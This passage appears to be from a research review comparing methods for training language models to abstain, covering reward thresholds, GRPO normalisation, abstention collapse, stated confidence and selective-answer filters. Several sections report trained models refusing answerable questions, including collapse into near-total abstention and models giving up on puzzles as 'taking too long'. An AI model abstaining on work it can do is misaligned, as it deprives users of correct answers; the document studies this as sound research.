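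Abstention explains only part of R-Tuning's loss, since the model got only 27% of the few problems it answered right. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG's reference answers, with no abstentions, also cut GSM8K accuracy to 16.3%, whereas fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning left it at 79.5%. R-Tuning therefore probably made the model worse at mathematics as well as less willing to answer, because it trained on short answers without reasoning.

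A poor grader can also make a model trained with TruthRL abstain too much. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. Strict rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so training rewards answering less than it should.

### The threshold that a reward implies

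With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average. If an abstention earns *r*, answering is better when

*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2

At TruthRL's default of *r* = 0, the threshold is 50%, so losing some correct answers is part of the design. If the model has a 40% chance of getting each of ten questions right, it should abstain on all ten, which loses about four right answers and avoids about six wrong ones.

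*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) instead fixes the abstention reward at 0 and varies the penalty λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has the higher expected reward when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). The two designs set the same threshold when λ = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*), so TruthRL's default corresponds to λ = 1.

If training followed this rule, changing the reward would control how often a model answers. Wei and colleagues found roughly this when they trained Llama with three different abstention rewards and tested it on CRAG with documents:

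| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | none | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first abstentions give up few correct answers relative to the errors they avoid. Moving from accuracy-only training to *r* = 0 reduces correct answers by 3.7 points and errors by 20.1 points. Going on to *r* = 0.5 reduces correct answers by another 6.1 points and errors by only 3.6 more.

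Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for an abstention, but their main score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model trained with *r* = 0.5 scores 51.6, against 49.2 for the model trained with *r* = 0.

### An abrupt drop in coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the abstention reward gave much weaker control over coverage when they used TruthRL on factual questions without documents. With Qwen2.5-7B, they tried rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. At −1, where an abstention gets the same reward as an error, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly on all three datasets, although answering still has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is above 5%. Raising the reward further changed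 coverage little and did not always lower it.

Their main experiments show the same insensitivity in three models:

| Model | Dataset | Coverage at *r* = −0.5 | *r* = 0 | *r* = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 52% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 19% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 20% | 20% | 19% |
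| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 74% | 77% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 92% | 90% | 92% |

The threshold rises from 25% to 75% across the table, but coverage changes by less than 5 points in eight of the nine rows. The largest change, for Llama on PopQA, is in the opposite direction from what was expected.

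Part of the explanation may be that a model without documents usually either can recall a fact or can't, with few questions in between. Thresholds of 25% and 75% could therefore select nearly the same questions.

GRPO's division by σ probably contributes too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled five responses per question. In a group with four wrong answers and one abstention, the division gives the abstention an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5, whether the abstention reward *r* is −0.9 or +0.5. At *r* = −1 all five rewards are equal and there is no update. Raising *r* from −1 to −0.9 therefore takes the push towards abstention in such a group from zero to full strength.

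Groups that also contain right answers push the other way, and the two effects balance at some value of *p*. For a group of five with exactly one abstention, averaging over how many of the other four answers are right gives this break-even point:

| Abstention reward | Intended threshold | Break-even point with division by σ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 5% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 38% |
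| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 62% |

(This calculation is not in the paper.) The division turns an intended threshold of 5% into one of about 30% and brings the later thresholds closer together. Without the division, the break-even point equals the intended threshold. No one has repeated the TruthRL sweep without it to see how much of the drop disappears.

### Where control was smoother

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with four abstention rewards on the four-option medical questions of MedMCQA:

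| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-2B: right | Granite-2B: abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right | Qwen-3-4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Qwen's abstention rate rose gradually, and its error rate fell from 39.3% at the lowest reward to 10.3% at the highest. Neither model abstained at *r* = −0.5, which fits the rule, because a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

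Granite went from rarely abstaining to always abstaining over the same range. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the two models differ by far too much for sampling error to explain.

On open-ended mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, by contrast, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of questions before training, too few for reinforcement learning to build on. Training with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its accuracy from about 50% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained.

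Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it to abstain on questions it had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. The abstention rate then rose gradually as *r* increased, from 5% at *r* = −0.95 to 44% at −0.5 and 96% at 0. But the fine-tuning had made the answers much worse. At *r* = −0.95, the model answered 95% of the questions and got only 27% of those right.

A milder version replaced a random 30% of the target answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 61% of the questions, and 57% of its answers were right. If 39% of the other model's answers had been withheld at random, 66% of the rest would have been right. In this experiment, teaching the model to abstain had no benefit that could justify the loss of correct answers.

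Mohamadi and colleagues found smoother control on the harder MATH problems with Qwen3.5-4B. They call their method Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each penalty:

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
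| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 avoids about six errors for each correct answer lost. Raising it from 5 to 10 loses almost eight correct answers for each error avoided. That trade is still good for a user who considers an error ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but very poor for most others.

The smoother control may be partly due to this team's use of a version of GRPO that does not divide by σ. That cannot be the only reason, because Wei and colleagues did divide by σ and still saw coverage fall steadily on CRAG. Questions the model has a middling chance of answering correctly probably also help, and multi-step problems or noisy documents may supply more of them than plain factual recall.

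### Correct answers that the model could still give

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, while the model trained without a penalty got about 85% right.

The model answered most of those puzzles when it was given more attempts. When the researchers repeated each puzzle until the model answered, up to 64 times, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%, but its error rate rose from 3% to 7%. The model trained without a penalty reached 88% with majority voting. The penalty therefore seems to have made the model answer less often without making it worse at the puzzles.

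The model often gave up partway through a solution. Of 44 abstentions the researchers read, 59% mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". In such cases the model has no finished answer, so a user could not recover one by overriding the abstention and would have to ask again.

Higher penalties sometimes led to needless abstention. The model trained with λ = 10 abstained in 72% of attempts on one puzzle that the model trained without a penalty solved every time. It also abstained every time on a puzzle that the other model solved in 87.5% of attempts, but this was reasonable because 87.5% is below the 91% threshold for answering.

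Around step 80 of training, the λ = 10 model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 the rate was back to about 10%. The λ = 20 model ended up abstaining on everything.

### Adjusting the push for each question

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed abstention reward treats all questions as equally difficult. It estimates each question's difficulty from *p̂*, the share of the model's attempted answers in the group that are right, and proposes an abstention reward of 1 − 2*p̂*. This reward ranges from +1 when every attempt is wrong to −1 when every attempt is right.

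This strengthens the incentive but leaves the threshold at 50%, the same as under TruthRL. Attempting an answer earns 2*p̂* − 1 on average, which is less than the 1 − 2*p̂* earned by saying "I don't know" exactly when *p̂* is below 50%.

Adding the new reward directly to GRPO causes what Pan and colleagues call the coupling problem. Suppose a group has one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. Increasing the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 raises the group's mean reward and lowers the right answer's advantage from 1.89 to 1.26. The model therefore learns less from rare successes on hard questions. In their test, this version lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points.

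TIAR avoids this by calculating advantages with TruthRL's usual rewards, then adding 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention. Right and wrong answers keep their original advantages.

The benefit is hard to see in the results. The main measure is an F1 score that rewards a model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and answering the rest. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would produce, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for TruthRL. Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps. Multiplying the added term by 0.3 made both measures much worse, although multiplying it by 0 or 0.5 worked well. This suggests that differences between runs may be larger than the method's effect.

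### Why a model can stop answering altogether

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how a reward meant to produce selective abstention can instead silence a model. Let *P* be the probability that the model answers a question, and let *v* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) be the score that determines it. If answering earns *m* on average and abstaining earns 0, the expected reward is *P* · *m*. Its slope with respect to *v* is

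*P*(1 − *P*) · *m*

When *P* is close to zero, the slope is too. A model that almost never answers gets almost no evidence about whether answering would increase its reward.

Many training runs also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on a measure of difference between probability distributions called KL divergence. One might expect this penalty to pull a silent model back. But if the starting score was *v*₀ and the penalty has weight β, its pull is

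*P*(1 − *P*) · β(*v*₀ − *v*)

which contains the same vanishing factor. Take a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, with β = 0.01:

| Probability of answering | *P*(1 − *P*) | Pull towards the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The pull weakens as the model moves further away. The total penalty for always abstaining is also small, at 0.01 × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02. If the model would lose more than this on average by answering as it did at the start, it would do better to always abstain.

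So far this explains only why the model says "I don't know" to questions where answering loses reward. It also stops answering other questions because the same parameters control the decision for every question. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 20% chance on the rest, with λ = 4.5. Answering gets an average reward of 0.45 on the easier half and −3.4 on the harder half. The quickest way to improve the overall average is to make all answers less likely, even on the easy questions. By the time the model stops losing reward on the hard questions, it hardly answers the easy ones either, so it gets little signal to start answering them again.

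Che and colleagues prove that the collapse would not occur if each question had its own independent control. The collapse also requires that answering every question loses reward on average. During a collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

Dividing by σ changes the rule again once answers become rare. A group of *G* responses then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the threshold for answering is 50%. With λ = 4.5 the intended threshold is 82%, so training would encourage answers that should be withheld, such as those with a 60% chance of being right. Discarding groups in which all rewards are equal does not prevent the collapse, because the expected reward update per sampled response stays the same.

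### Testing the collapse

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer. They did not divide by σ.

In all three training runs, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps on 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. Overall accuracy on these questions would have dropped to almost zero, even though full-coverage accuracy was intact.

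To isolate the cause, they repeated the runs without the reward from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. In the collapsed model, the gradients of both the reward and the pull towards the starting model were essentially zero.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. The model gave almost no answers for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, with the median returning to 100% and the mean to 65%. A collapse may therefore be temporary, but few training runs would last long enough to show whether it is.

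The medical experiments of Jha and colleagues fit the idea that a model collapses into abstaining only if answering everything would lose reward. Granite answered 47% of questions correctly before training. It rarely abstained when the threshold was 37.5%, but abstained on most questions at 50% and on all of them at 65%. Qwen started at 67.5% accuracy, above every threshold tested, and did not collapse.

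Meeting the condition does not guarantee a collapse. In the CRAG experiment with documents, the untrained Llama model was right on 53% of the questions it answered, well below the 75% threshold that *r* = 0.5 implies, yet the trained model still answered two thirds of the questions. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL and TIAR avoid runaway refusal because their training questions may not meet the condition, and because their penalty is already 1, so dividing by σ does not change the threshold. Che and colleagues used a separate answer-or-refuse token and a mixture built to trigger the problem in their own experiments, and have not tested refusals written in free text.

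Their proposed fix removes abstention from training and uses RLCR's reward with the correctness term doubled. The user then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Because the model always reports a confidence, the training signal cannot disappear as it does when the model stops answering.

With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, while its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in one run. These experiments used a linear classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activations, so they do not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

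## Telling the model a risk threshold or asking for its confidence

Training with a fixed abstention reward builds one risk threshold into the model, so a different threshold requires training another model. To avoid retraining, the user can state a threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Alternatively, the model can always answer and state its confidence, and a program can withhold answers whose confidence is below the threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on the same model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.

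### A penalty for every threshold

The first design takes its scoring rule from OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, which *Nature* later published under a new title (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). For a threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above *t*. Mohamadi and colleagues trained with the same rule, but didn't write it in terms of the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

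OpenAI proposed the rule for tests, not for training. It found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and it wants test instructions to state the threshold and the penalty, as some school exams do. When the penalty isn't stated, a model that often says "I don't know" does best under some penalties, and one that rarely says it does best under others. Stating the penalty could in principle let a single model do best under all of them, but this doesn't show that training can produce such a model.

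### Averaging the penalties gives a Brier-type reward

The two designs are closely related. Wu and colleagues first rescale the rule so that the penalty stays finite as *t* approaches 1. Multiplying all three rewards by 2(1 − *t*) and adding 2*t* − 1 does not change which choice is best at a given threshold:

| Outcome | Original reward | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | 0 | 2*t* − 1 |
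| Wrong answer | −*t*/(1 − *t*) | −1 |

Now suppose the model states a confidence *q*, and a program shows the answer whenever *t* is at most *q*. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a right answer earns on average

∫₀^*q* 1 d*t* + ∫_*q*¹ (2*t* − 1) d*t* = *q* + (*q* − *q*²) = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

and a wrong answer earns −*q* + (*q* − *q*²) = −*q*². These are exactly RLCR's rewards. A model trained on it practises for every threshold at once, without seeing any of them.

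Without the rescaling, the rewards average to *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, which is the Brier-log hybrid that did badly in one of Tan and colleagues' runs. (Wu and colleagues don't make this link in their paper.) Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which turns the average into a scaled-down log score.

### The model that ignored its threshold

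Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the first design, they drew a new threshold for each training example, stated it in the prompt along with the penalty, and trained with GRPO. They tested the model on AIME 2024 at intervals up to step 60.

The model abstained about equally often regardless of the threshold in the prompt. It declined questions even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, so its overall accuracy was often lower than that of the accuracy-only model. At *t* = 1, where it should never have risked an error, it still gave wrong answers. The share of wrong answers shrank during training, but the ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the threshold rose.

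The loss at *t* = 0 came at least partly from the model answering less often. Wu and colleagues did not force it to answer the questions it declined, so we can't tell from this run whether its answers also got worse. They say the changing thresholds made the training signal too noisy, and they call these experiments preliminary.

### What happened when the model stated a confidence

For the second design, Wu and colleagues mostly used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Because the critic is trained to minimise squared error, its prediction at the end of an answer is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. They tested this estimate as a third source of confidence. It requires no change to the reward, so the model giving the answers is trained only for accuracy.

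The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The ECE in the table is a smoothed version that does not depend on bins. AUGRC, where lower is better, is again calculated from accuracy and AUROC.

| Model and source of confidence | Full-coverage accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Signal-to-noise gain | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.310 |
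| Accuracy-only, stated | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.254 |
| Brier-type reward, stated | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.206 |
| Log-type reward, stated | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.236 |
| Accuracy-only, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.115 |

Neither calibration reward shows a loss of accuracy. But with 100 problems the standard error of each score is about 5 points, and the two accuracy-only rows already differ by 2.6. The results on the even smaller AIME sets are similar:

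| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 46.6% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy-only | 70.5% | 60.8% | not reported |
| Brier-type reward | 75.5% | 62.1% | 5.8% |
| Log-type reward | 70.1% | 63.8% | not reported |
| Accuracy-only, with critic | 70.2% | 62.7% | 3.1% |

The gain in calibration is much larger than any of these differences. The model trained with the Brier-type reward had an ECE of 0.03 on AIME 2024 and 0.08 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.22 and 0.30 for the model trained only for accuracy.

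Wu and colleagues also report how often each model makes the right choice on BeyondAIME if a program withholds every answer with less than 50% confidence. Together with the model's accuracy when no answers are withheld, this figure limits what share of problems it could have answered and what share of those answers could have been right. These limits imply that the model trained with the Brier-type reward answered at most 61% of the problems and got at least 64% of those right. The accuracy-only model got at most 37% of its answers right, because it stated high confidence for nearly everything.

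SimpleQA was a harder test for a model trained only on mathematics. The Brier-type reward barely changed accuracy, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so the model's confidence became more useful for ranking answers. But ECE was still 0.46, so a user could not treat the confidence as the probability that an answer was correct. With a 50% threshold, the model would have answered 40% to 52% of the questions and got at most 11% of those right. The critic's estimate transferred worse, with an ECE of 0.67, although its AUROC was 0.73.

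### Why the signal-to-noise gain can favour a weak model

Wu and colleagues' headline result is that their small model beats GPT-5 on signal-to-noise gain, by 0.81 to 0.21 for the best version trained with a Brier-type reward. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the number of right answers a model gives divided by the number of wrong ones. The gain is the logarithm of

(ratio averaged over all thresholds) / (ratio when the model answers everything)

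where the averaged ratio adds up the right and the wrong answers over all thresholds before dividing.

An answer with stated confidence *q* passes a share *q* of all thresholds, so accuracy cancels out and the gain simplifies to

ln(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers)

(The simplification is not in the paper.) The Brier-type model's gain of 0.80 therefore means that its average confidence was 2.2 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. For GPT-5, it was 1.2 times as high.

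The score ignores how many questions a model can answer, and it can even penalise a model for being able to answer more. Take two perfectly calibrated models that only ever state 90% or 10%:

| Model | Questions at 90% | Questions at 10% | Accuracy | AUROC | Signal-to-noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 80% | 26% | 0.83 | 1.68 |
| Strong | 80% | 20% | 74% | 0.83 | 0.93 |

With a threshold of 50%, both models get 90% of their answers right, but the strong model answers four times as many questions. The strong model's gain is lower because it makes a large share of its few errors at 90% confidence, which raises its average confidence when wrong. The weak model makes most of its errors at 10% confidence.

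On BeyondAIME, AUROC supports the claim that the small model recognises its errors better than GPT-5 does. But GPT-5 may still be the better choice for someone who can filter answers, because it gets about half as many questions wrong and so has a far better AUGRC. The gain is also misleading among the small models, where the log-type reward does better than the Brier-type reward on gain but worse on accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC.

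### A small response to the threshold on factual questions

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested the threshold design with a control that Wu and colleagues lacked. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, with a threshold *t* of 60%, 75% or 90% in the prompt. In one version, the reward matched the threshold in the prompt: 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The control used the same prompts, but its reward was always calculated with *t* = 75%. They trained each version three times.

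The test used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which did not appear in either version's training. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 points with matching rewards and by 2.2 points in the control. This small drop therefore came from the wording of the prompt, and the matching rewards did not add to it.

The matching rewards raised the score per question by an average of 0.036 over the two test thresholds, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084. They lowered the score in one of the three training runs. On Natural Questions the estimate was 0.054, and its interval also included zero. The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect.

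Training did make the model much more cautious overall. Given the same prompts, the untrained model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions. After training with matching rewards, it answered 28%, and its selective accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. It gave 24 fewer right answers and 28 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Terven and colleagues did not make the trained model answer every question, so its accuracy on the full set is unknown.

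One reason for the weak response, they point out, is that changing *t* adds the same amount to every reward when every sampled answer to a question is an attempt. Subtracting the group's mean reward then removes that amount, so the threshold can affect training only through groups that contain both attempts and abstentions.

### A training recipe that did respond to the threshold

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* attributes the failure of Wu and colleagues' first design to GRPO's division by σ, which may also have weakened TruthRL's abstention reward. After this division, only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions still carry information about the penalty, and such groups became rare during training. Sampling 16 answers per question instead of 8 did not fix the problem.

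Without the division, a threshold of 90% produces penalties 81 times as large as a threshold of 10%, and the high thresholds dominate training. Multiplying all rewards by 1 − *t* makes training stable, but the model then failed to distinguish the thresholds. Terven and colleagues used these same scaled rewards, which may explain their weak result. RLEC solves the problem by starting with the original penalties and gradually moving to the smaller ones.

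RLEC trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions. When the requested threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model answered fell from about 81% to 51% across eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The score in the table gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, where *t* is the threshold, and averages over ten thresholds.

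| Model | Measure | Accuracy-only | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Full-coverage accuracy | 58.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Score | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B | Full-coverage accuracy | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Score | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

Neither design shows more than a small loss of accuracy, though each figure comes from a single training run. For the larger model, the two risk-coverage curves are about equally good. RLEC's curve is slightly lower when all questions are weighted equally, and RLCR's is slightly lower when all benchmarks are. RLEC can also reach lower coverage. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points, which limits the thresholds a user can choose between. RLEC responded to much finer changes in the threshold.

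A model can follow a threshold without reaching the requested accuracy. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the smaller RLEC model's selective accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 points, compared with 40 points for RLCR.

### Changing only the prompt

Some of this control may be available without training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its confidence, tell it the payoff for each outcome and give it five principles about honesty and evidence. In the main version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.4, which implies a confidence threshold of 70%. When the model abstains, they ask for its best guess, so accuracy across all questions can be calculated from the published rates.

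| Model, on PopQA | Coverage: plain prompt | I-CALM | Full-coverage accuracy: plain prompt | I-CALM | Selective accuracy: I-CALM | Confidence filter, same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 56% | 46% | 45% | 64% | 68% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 71% | 56% | 54% | 68% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 45% | 31% | 27% | 48% | 43% |

The models mostly changed which questions they answered, though Llama's best guesses also got worse. The last two columns compare letting the model decide whether to answer with filtering its answers by stated confidence. Filtering was clearly better for GPT-5 mini and clearly worse for Llama, and the difference for Gemini was within the margin of error.

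Raising the announced penalty for an error from 1 to 100 barely changed how often GPT-5 mini withheld its wrong answers (48% with the smaller penalty and 47% with the larger), though it should have raised the model's confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%. The model responded much more to the reward for abstaining. When it was not asked for its confidence, the share of questions it answered fell from 56% to 25%, and it became worse at choosing which answers to withhold.

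### Where to make the decision

Wu and colleagues' comparison favours keeping the decision to answer outside the trained model, but the threshold run used GRPO and the Brier-type run used PPO, so the algorithm may account for some of the difference. GRPO alone can't explain the threshold run's failure, because the log-type reward worked with it. But stated confidences give the answers in a group many different rewards, so GRPO's division by the rewards' standard deviation erases less information than it does when there are only three possible outcomes.

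RLEC shows that a model can learn to follow a stated threshold, with accuracy and risk-coverage curves close to those of RLCR, so the advantages of stated confidence are mainly practical. RLCR's reward needs no schedule to limit large penalties, and the model still answers every question, so a user can measure full-coverage accuracy directly. If the confidences are too high on a new kind of question, as they were on SimpleQA, the user can correct them or move the threshold using labelled examples. With a model that decides for itself whether to answer, the user can only request a different threshold and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

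## Abstention training against accuracy training with a separate filter

A program that decides which answers to show can use any score that ranks the answers, not just the model's stated confidence, and the model can be trained only for accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this arrangement at matched coverage with three methods that train the model to abstain. They wanted to know whether abstention training reduces errors by improving the choice of what to withhold or by improving the answers.

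### Splitting risk into two abilities

Suppose the starting model answers all *N* questions and gets a share *r*₀ of them wrong. After training or filtering, the system answers a share *c*. The number of errors can change in three ways. The system may correct an answer that was wrong, break an answer that was right, or withhold an answer that was wrong. The errors that remain are therefore

*r*₀*N* − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

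Dividing by the *cN* questions answered gives the risk:

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) · *G*_dis

The answering ability, *G*_ans, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of questions answered. The distinguishing ability, *G*_dis, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong.

Take 100 questions, of which the starting model gets 50 wrong, and two systems that each answer 50:

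| | Starting model with a filter | Model trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld questions the starting model got wrong | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0 | 4 |
| Right answers broken | 0 | 1 |
| Errors left | 10 | 7 |
| Risk | 20% | 14% |

Both systems have a distinguishing ability of 80%. The trained model has an answering ability of 3/50, or 6%, and its risk is 100% − 6% − 80% = 14%. A filter doesn't change the model's answers, so its answering ability is always zero.

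The factor (1 − *c*)/*c* determines how much distinguishing ability affects risk. At 50% coverage, each additional point of distinguishing ability lowers risk by one point. At 20% coverage, it lowers risk by four points, because the system leaves four questions unanswered for each one it answers.

The formula is exact, but the two abilities are not fully independent. A model that abstains gives no answer to grade, so *G*_dis depends on what the starting model would have said. As a result, learning new answers can lower a model's distinguishing score. In an example that is not from the paper, training teaches the model ten new answers, and it then answers 50 questions without any errors. It scores 20% for answering and 80% for distinguishing if it withholds ten answers it knew before training, but 0% and 100% if it withholds the ten it has just learned.

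### Four ways to score an answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested four sources of confidence. The simplest was the average log probability of the tokens in the final answer. For another, called P(True), they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False".

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers sampled ten extra responses and put two in the same group if each implied the other. If a share *p*ⱼ of the responses falls in group *j*, the entropy is

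*H* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

The entropy is 0 if all ten responses mean the same thing, 0.61 if seven share one meaning and three share another, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. The filter withholds the answers to the questions with the highest entropy. It cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

A correctness probe reads the model's internal activations instead. The researchers recorded the activations *h* at the end of each response to the training questions, labelled the answer right or wrong, and fitted a logistic regression:

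probability of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Fitting the probe sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the language model unchanged. Once fitted, the probe adds almost no computation, whereas semantic entropy requires ten more responses to every question. But the probe needs labelled answers, and the researchers had to fit a new one for each trained model.

Neither method is always better. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues for combining entropy with a correctness probe. But for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models it tests, entropy alone ranked answers better than the probe or the combination on all three question sets.

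### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues first compared TruthRL, which rewards abstentions more than errors, with filters on the untrained starting model. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without retrieved documents. The table averages distinguishing ability over the nine combinations of model and dataset, at TruthRL's coverage in each. The figure for random withholding was calculated from the other published figures and equals the starting models' average error rate.

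| What decides | Share of withheld questions the starting model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Random withholding | 55% |
| Average log probability | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Compared with log probabilities, which are barely better than chance here, TruthRL seems to have learned a great deal about when to abstain. It has no such advantage over semantic entropy, which is within 1.4 points of TruthRL in all nine combinations and ahead in six.

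TruthRL still has the lower average risk, at 26.9% against 31.3% for the starting model filtered by semantic entropy. Its answering ability, which averages 5.1%, accounts for the whole difference. Its slightly worse choice of what to withhold raises its risk by about 0.7 points.

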